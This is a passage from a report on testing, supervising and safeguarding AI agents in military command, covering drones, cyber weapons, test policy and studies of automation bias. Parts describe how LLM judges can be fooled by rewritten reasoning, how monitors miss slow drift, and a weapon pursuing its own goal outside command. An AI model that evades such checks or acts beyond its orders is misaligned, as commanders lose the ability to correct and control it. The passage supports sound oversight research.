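The review is a preprint that surveys documents and includes no trial of a fielded system. Richard and colleagues say they mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also held about a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts. Their work is good evidence that the written methods rest on assumptions that agents could break, but it doesn't measure how often agents do so or how much harm results.

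### Claims that testing might still support

Even if nobody can support the claim that an agent is safe for command and control, testers may be able to support smaller claims. Richard and colleagues propose ten such claims, covering every assumption except human supervision, which they leave for later work.

An AI agent should have a limited role in a stated setting, testers should be able to recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software should check high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent takes them. The idea of a stated setting comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then test samples from that range. It transfers imperfectly to war, because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the specified range.

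Evaluators have to examine each step an agent took to spot a bad plan, because an agent might produce a sensible list of targets after consulting a database it had no permission to open. People can't read every record of every run, so some developers use another language model as a judge. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with human experts, no judge did well on every type of task. Other researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, which raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to explore results and decide what a person should look at, but not for certification.

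Another three claims deal with change over time. Testers should be able to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and get corrections in time to everything that relied on the bad information. Even the first takes many runs. If an agent completes 80% of its planning tasks before an update and 70% afterwards, testers would need about 290 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. To trace the cause, they can replay a recorded run and change one item in the agent's memory at a time. This works only if the software recorded where each item came from, which developers rarely arrange.

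The last four claims apply to teams of agents: that evidence about single agents still holds for the team, that testers can observe and test the messages between agents, that they can trace a failure to its origin, and that they can detect emergent behaviour. Testers can gather some evidence for these claims by planting a known error in one agent's message and recording which agents catch it, repeat it or make it worse. They can choose the errors from a published catalogue of 14 ways such teams fail.

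None of the ten can yet be used to certify a system. Many of the methods have appeared only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters. But unlike the claim that a system has been "rigorously tested", they are specific enough that a system can fail to meet them.

### Simulations, live trials, red teams and monitoring

Simulation is the only cheap way to run thousands of missions. It is good for finding clashes between written rules, and testers can use it to stage mass collisions or a week of heavy jamming without hurting anyone. But extra runs reduce only random error. If heat shuts down one real drone in twenty and the simulator does not model heat, a million runs will give a very precise failure rate that wrongly leaves out those shutdowns.

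In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies autonomous vehicles, argues that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden failures and that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could be catastrophic. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, also wants testers to use live data to check and update their digital models.

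Live trials expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as the hot antennas and heavy batteries in the Mojave. But they are slow and expensive, so testers get few of them, and safety rules limit how much jamming and live fire testers can use on a range. People from the same army play the opposing force, and they fight the way that army expects the enemy to fight.

A cyber red team searches for weaknesses instead of sampling typical missions. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt may only reflect a short visit or limits on which networks the team could touch. Repairing the flaws it finds may also help less than expected. If a system has 20 flaws and the team has a 30% chance of finding each, engineers can repair about six. An equally skilled enemy then has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁴) of finding at least one of the other 14.

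Two red teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If each finds six flaws and they have two in common, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 2 = 18. The true total is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

Monitoring in service is the only method that gathers evidence from encounters with the real enemy. That evidence arrives after people have started to rely on the system, and a drone that fails badly may never send back its records. Richard and colleagues find that current monitoring is better at detecting changes in the input data than changes in an agent's behaviour. They also warn that a monitor whose baseline is continually updated can absorb a slow decline, just as the drone's navigation filter absorbed an error of two metres a second. One remedy is to keep an exact copy of the system as approved,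 feed it a sample of the same live inputs, and compare its outputs with those of the system in use.

These methods work best when testers use the results of one to correct another. For example, if heat causes a failure in a live trial, testers should add that failure to the simulator. They should also include any attack a red team used to get into the system in the next live trial.

### Three passes and a failed mission

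Armed forces often test cyber security, autonomy and mission performance separately, with different teams and reports, so the drone group could pass all three tests and still fail in use.

In the cyber test, a red team cuts the data link and the defenders restore it in six minutes, within the ten the requirement allows. In the autonomy test, a drone that loses its link circles safely until the link returns, as its designers intended. In the mission test, with the link working, every drone leaves the enemy radar's coverage at least four minutes before the display comes back at 02:25.

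Now the enemy cuts the link just before the drones enter the coverage. They circle for six minutes, and some are still inside the coverage two minutes after the display starts working. All three reports are correct, but the cyber testers didn't know how much time the mission could spare, and the mission testers never tested with the link cut.

The Pentagon's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cyber testing during operational tests, with representative users and, where relevant, the other systems that exchange data with the one under test. In December 2024, *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers "full spectrum" survivability, replaced separate memoranda on electromagnetic effects, cloud services and one kind of cyber assessment.

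But the guidance is still split across several manuals. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports a separate manual for cyber tests during development. Test planners would have to combine these requirements in one trial to find the six-minute problem.

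Separate tests are still worth doing. If a trial combines jamming, a cyberattack and a new recogniser and the mission fails, testers will not know which one caused the failure. They can look for causes in separate tests, then use a combined trial to find out whether a system that passed each test can still complete the mission.

### US test rules and the people who apply them

The United States divides military testing into two stages. Developmental tests help engineers find faults while they can still change the design. Operational tests check whether ordinary troops can carry out a mission with the finished system. DOT&E oversees operational tests independently of the programme buying the system.

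Written guidance on developmental testing already covers much of what such a system needs. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) tells testers to examine emergent behaviour and how well people and machines work together. A later Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) recommends assurance cases, adversarial testing, and continuous testing as the software changes. It also recommends combining real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces in one test.

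This work requires staff, and DOT&E has had fewer since the defence secretary's cuts of May 2025. The Department of Defense memorandum ordering the cuts, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that the secretary expected to save $300 million a year.

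Sources disagree about the size of the Pentagon's testing office before it was cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians. A letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 posts and attributes that figure to GAO. All three report that 30 remained, so the cut was between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure.

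The office has since regained some of the lost posts. GAO's table shows 45 civilian posts by January 2026, and the cyber assessment group, which fell from ten to five, is back to nine. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons besides staffing. On GAO's figures, there were about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January. This suggests that the worst of the overload may have passed, though the ratio doesn't measure test quality. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

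The cut also ended the support of a contractor that manages the department's test data, and for about two months the remaining staff had no access to the central collection. Fast-track programmes, for which new drones and software are obvious candidates, are another gap in oversight. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites GAO's finding that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, and its concern that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests.

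The letter adds that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The signatories oppose the cuts and chose evidence that supports their view, though most of it comes from GAO. If the reports stay offline, outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the cuts have done any damage.

### New models within 30 days

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest AI models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud.

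The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must "eliminate blockers". Testing itself is probably one of the blockers, because the same sentence refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

There is a serious case for moving fast, because an 18-month delay leaves staff with an old model whose mistakes the new one may have fixed. If the old model gets 10% of answers wrong and the new one 6%, a headquarters that asks 1,000 questions a day would get about 7,200 more wrong answers over a six-month wait. The strategy also calls for putting software in soldiers' hands and collecting their comments "within days not years". That could avoid the late feedback from users that Jeffrey Ding blames for past accidents.

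The Department of War goes further and says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it offers no estimate of either risk. The error count above also gives every mistake the same weight. A new model could make fewer mistakes overall, yet one kind, such as merging reports about two different buildings, could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) before the cuts, support faster buying and more automated testing. But in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, they object to cutting experienced testers first. They say that few projects have shown that automated methods can replace realistic operational tests, and that the forces could be left with neither the testers nor the tools to replace them. They also expect the cuts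 to slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has measured.

Both men have an interest in defending their old office, and they wrote before the 30-day rule existed. Their point about trust is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. A commander under pressure could instead trust an untested system too much.

War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon for going from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight on 1 May 2026 without a matching increase in people to evaluate them. A presidential memorandum in June called for assurance and for deployment within a month, but didn't specify which office would provide the assurance or where the funding would come from. The office that does most of this work has lost staff, and the Pentagon relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks. The Pentagon also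 missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so its strategy hasn't yet produced the evidence from use that was supposed to make up for less testing beforehand.

Thirty days is long enough for some tests, since a computer can put 300 questions to a language model in an afternoon. Testing the model in a working headquarters, with officers, radios and drones, takes far longer. At ten missions a day, 300 missions would take all thirty days and leave no time to fix anything. New models arrive every few months, so testers would have to start again several times a year. The thirty-day goal is therefore much easier to defend for software that summarises cargo reports than for software that pairs drones with targets, but the strategy applies it to both.

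### Britain and Ukraine

Britain puts more weight on the written argument. Its Ministry of Defence has long required contractors to produce a safety case, an assurance case about safety, and in 2024 it issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. In a safety case, contractors have to explain why the test results should apply in service, which is the step that Richard and colleagues consider weakest.

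A safety case can still be written without a serious search for dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. Richard and colleagues included British documents in their review, so their doubts about testing agents apply to Britain too.

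Ukraine relies much more on evidence from the front. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try in combat and report on. The trials expose weapons to combat conditions, including Russian jamming, that no test range can match, but the troops bear the risk if a drone performs badly.

Combat reports are less useful for estimating a failure rate, because units keep the drones they like, lost aircraft leave few records, and nobody varies one condition at a time. The results also go out of date quickly. If Russian units change their jamming frequencies in June, a drone's success in March is weak evidence of how it will perform in July, so a foreign buyer needs to know when and where the drone flew as well as how often it hit its target.

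## What can a commander understand and control?

However thoroughly it was tested, a drone in service will sooner or later do something no tester saw. An officer then has to notice it, work out the cause and decide whether to step in. A person is "in the loop" if the machine can't act without their decision, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person can stop it. The officer who approves each attack in the drone example is in the loop. If the brigade lets the drones attack without approval, the officer is only on the loop and can't stop them once jamming cuts the link.

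### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues draw on research into how people work with machines to describe what effective supervision requires: a usable picture of what the system is doing and will probably do next, a sense of the limits of its performance, the authority to intervene, and enough time to do so. Combining AI, robotics and cyber capabilities in one system makes each of these harder to provide.

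The picture on the map is less reliable because an officer would not have time to check the satellite fix, the camera angle and the age of the report behind every symbol.

Officers usually learn a system's limits from experience. After a few weeks an officer may know that the target recogniser does badly in snow, but a retrained version may do well in snow and badly in fog. Richard and colleagues say that operators have to keep updating their understanding of such systems, so a single training course isn't enough.

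Combining these capabilities also divides authority. The brigade's officer can recall the drones, but the cyber team may answer to a different headquarters. If the officer calls off the mission, the cyberattack on the radar may continue. If the cyber team's superiors end that attack early, the drones may still be inside the radar's coverage.

The time available to step in may matter most. According to Richard and colleagues, it is consistently one of the best predictors of how well remote supervisors take over, and is often more important than their experience. People who have only been watching notice failures later and must work out what is happening before they can act. If that takes forty seconds and the drone's dive takes twenty, the supervisor will be too late to use a stop button.

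### Thirty drones and one officer

Suppose one officer supervises thirty drones, and each drone needs one 30-second decision every ten minutes:

30 × 30 seconds = 900 seconds = 15 minutes of work in every 10

After an hour, the officer has done 60 minutes of a 90-minute workload and still has 60 decisions to make. A new request now waits half an hour for an answer.

Twenty drones would fill the officer's time exactly, but only if their requests arrived evenly. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait, where u is the share of the officer's time that decisions take up:

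average wait = 30 seconds × u / (2 × (1 − u))

With twelve drones, u is 0.6 and the average wait is about 23 seconds. With eighteen drones, u is 0.9 and the average wait is 135 seconds, six times as long.

Even the assumption that requests arrive at random is optimistic, because one event can make every drone send a request for help at once. If jamming causes all twelve drones to do so, the last one receives a response after six minutes. At 150 kilometres an hour, it flies 15 kilometres in that time.

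Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that no universal limit is practical. The limit of twenty drones above applies only to the invented figures.

Hunt and colleagues studied what happens when the number of drones changes, as it would if the enemy shot some down. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second simulations in which 4 to 24 drones crossed a map and one disappeared. Participants had to report which of four colours the missing drone had been and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Someone guessing the colour would be right about a quarter of the time.

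Participants reported equal or higher workload after small decreases in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same, and equal or lower workload after small increases. An officer who has just lost two drones may therefore find the work no easier. These small changes had little effect on accuracy, but when the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

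Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would shift reported workload more, but the differences in workload shrank as the jumps got bigger. The researchers explain this as a mental "reset". That might be right, but they proposed it after the result contradicted part of their prediction. The participants also only had to watch, and didn't have to decide what any drone should do, which takes up most of the officer's time in the example.

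### A fault, an attack or a good decision

At 02:05 one of the twelve drones leaves its route and turns north. Its compass may be faulty, an attacker may be feeding it false signals, or it may have received a warning that the radar display will come back early and be correctly detouring to avoid the radar. The officer sees the same line on the map in all three cases, but each requires a different response. A faulty drone should return, a compromised one should lose its network access, and one that is correctly avoiding the radar should carry on.

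A commander can't rely on a drone's report about itself, because a fault or an attack can corrupt the report too. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) describes how Stuxnet deceived operators by showing them sensor readings it had recorded earlier. AI agents pose a further difficulty. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence can produce exactly the same output as one that has misunderstood the commander.

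The other drones' behavior provides better evidence. If only one drone turns north, a fault in that drone becomes more likely. If all twelve turn, they probably share a cause, which could be false signals, a bad update or a genuine warning.

When attacks are rare, an automatic alarm for compromised drones has the same problem with false alarms as network monitoring. Suppose the alarm detects 99% of compromised drones and wrongly goes off for 1% of healthy ones, and the enemy has compromised one drone in a thousand. Among 100,000 drones, it would go off correctly for 99 and wrongly for 999, so only about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

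If the enemy finds a new way in and compromises one drone in ten, about 92% of the alarms will be correct, even though the detector hasn't changed. But the officer doesn't know whether this has happened, and after weeks in which ten alarms out of eleven were false, the first wave of genuine alarms will look like more false ones.

A second detector with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If one drone in a thousand is compromised and both detectors go off for the same drone, that drone is compromised about 91% of the time. But if heat causes false alarms in both detectors, the second alarm adds little information.

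Researchers can measure diagnosis separately from other kinds of awareness. *FleetScape* (2026) reports a study in which pilots, one at a time, supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. To measure the pilots' awareness, researchers asked them questions that included why the automation had stopped each drone. A pilot could know where every drone was and still be unable to answer that question.

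### Recall, trust or disable

After an alarm, the officer can recall the drone, trust it or disable it. Suppose p is the chance that the drone is compromised. Disabling it is better than trusting it if:

p × harm a compromised drone would do > (1 − p) × cost of losing a healthy drone

If there is a 9% chance that a drone is compromised, disabling it makes sense only if the harm it could do is more than about ten times the loss from disabling a sound drone. The officer should probably disable a drone that carries explosives near friendly troops but keep trusting one that carries only a camera, unless it could feed false reports to the other drones. Recalling a suspect drone is also risky, because it may not obey, and if it does, a hostile machine could end up back at headquarters.

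When the drone loses contact, the officer can't do any of these things, so somebody has to choose its behaviour before launch. If it flies home, the enemy can protect a target by jamming the area around it. If it carries on, nobody can cancel the attack when a bus pulls up beside the launcher. If it shuts itself down, the enemy can disable it by jamming and may recover it intact.

When a drone goes silent, headquarters also can't tell from the silence alone whether it has crashed, been jammed or been captured. The brigade's own cyber agent may even have caused the silence, as in the telephone-exchange example.

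### Hawley and the Patriot crews

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 led the general in charge of the Army's air defence school to ask how crews could become vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's work on the problem, concluded that people are very bad at this. They can't stay highly alert for hours when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct results makes them stop checking.

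Patriot's automatic mode made matters worse because it gave crews few chances to influence an engagement. Crews had to understand how the software classified tracks to intervene well, but the Army had reduced their training and experience after the 1991 war. Training also concentrated on set drills, so crews struggled with cases they hadn't practised. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience developers and users would claim to have met the requirement if somebody was sitting at the console.

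The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the software's classification of a track. But by 2017 it hadn't lengthened training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

Hawley's account is the judgement of one very experienced specialist, and the Army never compared similar crews with different training. But Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so the account isn't just hindsight. Richard and colleagues cite other studies consistent with it, in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but also made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. They don't report the size of these effects.

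Hawley doesn't want a person to approve every shot. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who don't trust the automation enough will be overwhelmed. A supervisor needs as much expertise to know when to leave the machine alone as to know when to stop it.

### Wrong advice and right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either can get people killed. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 is an example of automation bias, and the Vincennes' attack on an airliner may be an example of algorithm aversion.

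*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

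The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The second row is more useful to a commander because it leaves out the trials where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice.

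The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, so someone whose first answer already matched correct advice would count as rejecting it. The number of trials suggests they kept such cases. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials, and they analysed 516. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias is therefore weak.

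The researchers suggest that military education and training may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, answering 77% correctly compared with 52% for the other group, though the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets did the task three years after the other group, when more people had used AI tools, and received a small amount of course credit. Neither group was tested in conditions like combat.

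In the study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good judgement, and trusting a tested system more is sensible if the label is honest. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label was unrelated to its accuracy. The result could be a warning, because a supplier's claim of "rigorous testing" could influence officers in the same way.

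A little knowledge of AI may not help either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn reported on 9,000 adults from the wider study that included the 702. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short course could conceivably move soldiers from too little trust to too much. However, the study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered its AI knowledge questions correctly.

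Better software can also be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a recogniser improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, it makes a tenth as many errors, but the officer may catch a smaller share of them.

### How decisions move without an order

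A decision can pass from a person to software without any change in formal authority. Suppose the commander tells the brigade to find the launchers first and a fuel depot second. At 01:50 the planning software receives a report of fuel lorries and moves five drones to the depot. Richard and colleagues would count this as control passing to the software, but the officer's screen shows only an updated plan. By the time the commander hears of it, other units may have changed their plans to match, and reversing the change could cause more confusion than accepting it.

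The officer's approval can also become routine and lose its meaning. The more recommendations the software produces, the less time the officer has to review each one, so reviews are shortest when the fighting is fastest. At 20 recommendations an hour, the officer has three minutes for each. If a busy night doubles that to 40, the officer has 90 seconds, though nobody ordered quicker reviews.

The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether the officer is still deciding anything. An officer who approves 99% of 1,000 recommendations may have rejected the only ten bad ones, or may have rejected ten of 50 bad ones and approved the other 40. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. That helps, but those records leave out the bad recommendations that the officer approved, so somebody also has to check a sample of the approvals.

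Settings can shift decisions too, as when Patriot's automatic mode turned an order to prepare the launchers into an order to fire.

### When a commander is responsible

If a commander deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, ordinary criminal law on war crimes applies. The law is harder to apply when the weapon's own choices cause an outcome the commander didn't intend. The international lawyers Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the commander might then be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates.

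Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets the main conditions for holding commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates. It must also be shown that the commander knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for investigation. The crimes must also be causally linked to the failure of command.

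The doctrine of command responsibility was developed for human subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon is similar to a soldier, because both make independent decisions within a command system. A court might disagree, because a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind and it's unclear how a machine could have one.

If a court did accept the comparison, a commander couldn't avoid liability by claiming not to understand the technology. Under the "should have known" standard, commanders have to learn what their weapons can and can't do, look for signs of trouble and question the information the weapons give them. They don't have to predict every action or inspect every line of code. A commander who made a reasonable assessment that proved wrong wouldn't be liable.

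This seems to leave a gap, because the less predictable a weapon is, the easier it is to argue that nobody should have foreseen the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias partly close the gap by looking at the decision to launch. They say a reasonable commander wouldn't send a weapon into an environment where it is beyond control, untested or impossible to predict reliably. The commander could foresee that such an attack might happen, even if not its details.

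The duty also continues after launch. If commanders learn that a cyber weapon's actions are about to result in a crime, they must try to change its instructions or switch it off. If they can't reach it because it's inside a closed network, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that they may have to warn the enemy. Few commanders would willingly do that, because it would reveal the operation.

They make an exception for a weapon that pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's framework, because the commander then lacks effective control. A weapon that carries out its orders but processes information badly is still within that framework. The diagnosis problem therefore also affects legal cases, because investigators would have to establish which of these happened, possibly after the agent had erased itself.

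Command responsibility applies only if a crime occurred, so it wouldn't cover many bad outcomes, however careless the planning was. The telephone exchange in the earlier example carried air-defence data as well as ambulance calls, so it may have been a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians wasn't excessive. The Rome Statute's standard also isn't universal. The United States, Russia and China aren't parties to it, and earlier international tribunals required that the commander already had some information pointing to the crimes.

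### The dispute over the human in the loop

In a 2018 report for CNAS, Danzig doubted that a human in the loop does much good, and he wants designers to build in safeguards from the start. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based on an interview with Danzig, explains his doubts. Most people in modern war see the enemy only through screens. If a machine supplies all the data for a decision, the person who makes it isn't really an independent check. If a program wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, for example, a person still decides whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country.

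The size of this problem depends on what the person can see. To take invented figures, suppose a recogniser is wrong about 5% of the targets it proposes. An officer who can check a separate heat image might catch 60% of the errors, leaving 2% of the targets wrong. An officer who sees only the label and the map might catch one error in twenty, leaving 4.75% wrong. Both officers would satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the loop.

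Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. In *Humans in the Loop*, legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person may be better at judging unusual cases, but not necessarily with only ten seconds to decide at the end of a long shift.

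One can argue, however, that commanders have never fully controlled their forces. A captain who sends a platoon over a hill can't predict what each soldier will do. Armies accept this because the captain sets the aim and limits, knows the platoon's training and can discipline anyone who disobeys. Buchan and Tsagourias's comparison of a cyber weapon with a soldier relies on the same idea. On this view, requiring a commander to understand every action of a drone sets a standard that no human unit could meet.

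That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect prediction, but it doesn't show that delegating to software is as safe as delegating to soldiers. A soldier who finds a school where the map shows a barracks will probably hesitate and may radio for advice, even without a rule about that building. Soldiers also fear punishment, and unlike copies of the same program, they rarely all make the same mistake. Buchan and Tsagourias note that commanders control such weapons through technical means, but soldiers through personal contact and institutions. So if the technical means fail, the commander has much less to fall back on.

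The comparison also leaves out the people who keep the software working. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that automation usually creates new human work around the machine as well as replacing some. It cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas thought that no human mind could grasp all the conditions that the programme's interacting software might produce. Other military software had become reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, and the Navy flew them to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. By the same reasoning, a commander may be able to manage software that nobody fully understands when a campaign is long, but not during a fifteen-minute gap in radar coverage.

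More optimistic writers think people can learn to control these machines. CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* says that frightening stories about AI underestimate human ingenuity, which people can use to control autonomous devices as well as to invent them. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that a screen or control panel helps a person control a weapon if it is easy to use and the operator has the right training. But ease of use and proper training become harder to achieve as the weapon gains autonomy, and displays that explain an AI system's reasoning can add enough complexity to reduce control.

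The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to Richard and colleagues, showing operators more of what the automation is doing tends to improve their awareness and performance. But explanations that are hard to follow, or that merely make an answer sound plausible, can lead operators to rely on the automation too much. The officer in the drone example would probably gain more from seeing the original image and the quality of the satellite fix than from reading a justification of the label "launcher".

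The case for training is stronger, though it's unclear from the West Point results how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually, from their own experience of when the system fails, and to practise difficult cases instead of set drills. That takes years in the same job, so an army that moves its operators every year or two will keep losing that experience, however good their screens are.

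## Which designs and rules reduce the added risk?

Training helps an officer recognise a failure, but a fifteen-minute radar gap may leave no time to respond. Designers can limit in advance how far a failure spreads and how much harm it does, and rules can require armed forces to take these precautions.

Precautions also cost missions. Suppose a drone has five safeguards and each wrongly stops 2% of sound missions. If these errors are independent, the share of sound missions that at least one safeguard stops is:

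1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A force that judged each safeguard separately might call all five cheap and still lose almost a tenth of its missions.

### Keeping networks and functions apart

Separating the parts of a system keeps an attack or fault in one from reaching the others. An intruder who gets into the camera software shouldn't be able to reach the flight controls. Engineers can put the two on different computers or divide one computer into partitions. They can also use a data diode, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data flows only one way.

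A one-way data link (a diode) that carried the drones' reports to headquarters would protect the drones from an intruder there, but headquarters couldn't use that link to recall them. People also carry data by hand between separated networks. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and malicious code spread to classified networks, as deputy defence secretary William Lynn disclosed in 2010. A force that separates its networks therefore has to give staff an approved way to move the data they need.

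### HACMS and the uncrewed helicopter

The best public evidence that separation can withstand skilled attackers comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. It relied on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. Such a proof covers every input its assumptions allow, not just the inputs someone tested.

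The most important proof concerned seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its Australian developers had proved that its code matched its specification and that a program couldn't write to memory without permission. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) puts the proof work at 18 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,000 person-years, so the HACMS teams concentrated on small, critical parts.

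When the programme began, a red team took control of a small quadcopter running its original software. After engineers rebuilt the software, the red team spent six weeks with the full source code and couldn't break in. The engineers then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They kept some of its old code, including the camera software, and put it in a partition on seL4. The red team started with control of that partition and couldn't reach the flight controls. In a 2017 flight with a safety pilot aboard, attacks through the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course.

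The proofs covered only part of the helicopter's code and assumed that the hardware worked as documented, so they did not show that the whole helicopter was safe. They also offered no protection against false inputs. For example, verified navigation software would follow a false satellite position that drifts by two metres a second just as it would follow a true one. A learned target recogniser is even harder to verify, because nobody can define a target such as "launcher" precisely enough for a proof.

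DARPA's later programmes worked on some of these limits. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering developed tools for designing protection into a system from the start, and PROVERS is meant to let engineers without special training keep proofs up to date as software changes. Another programme, Assured Autonomy, covered learned components, partly by having simpler software monitor them.

### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

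In a design the computer scientist Lui Sha called Simplex, a complex controller, which may use machine learning, flies a drone while a simple monitor checks whether it is nearing a safety limit. If it is, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between the controllers.

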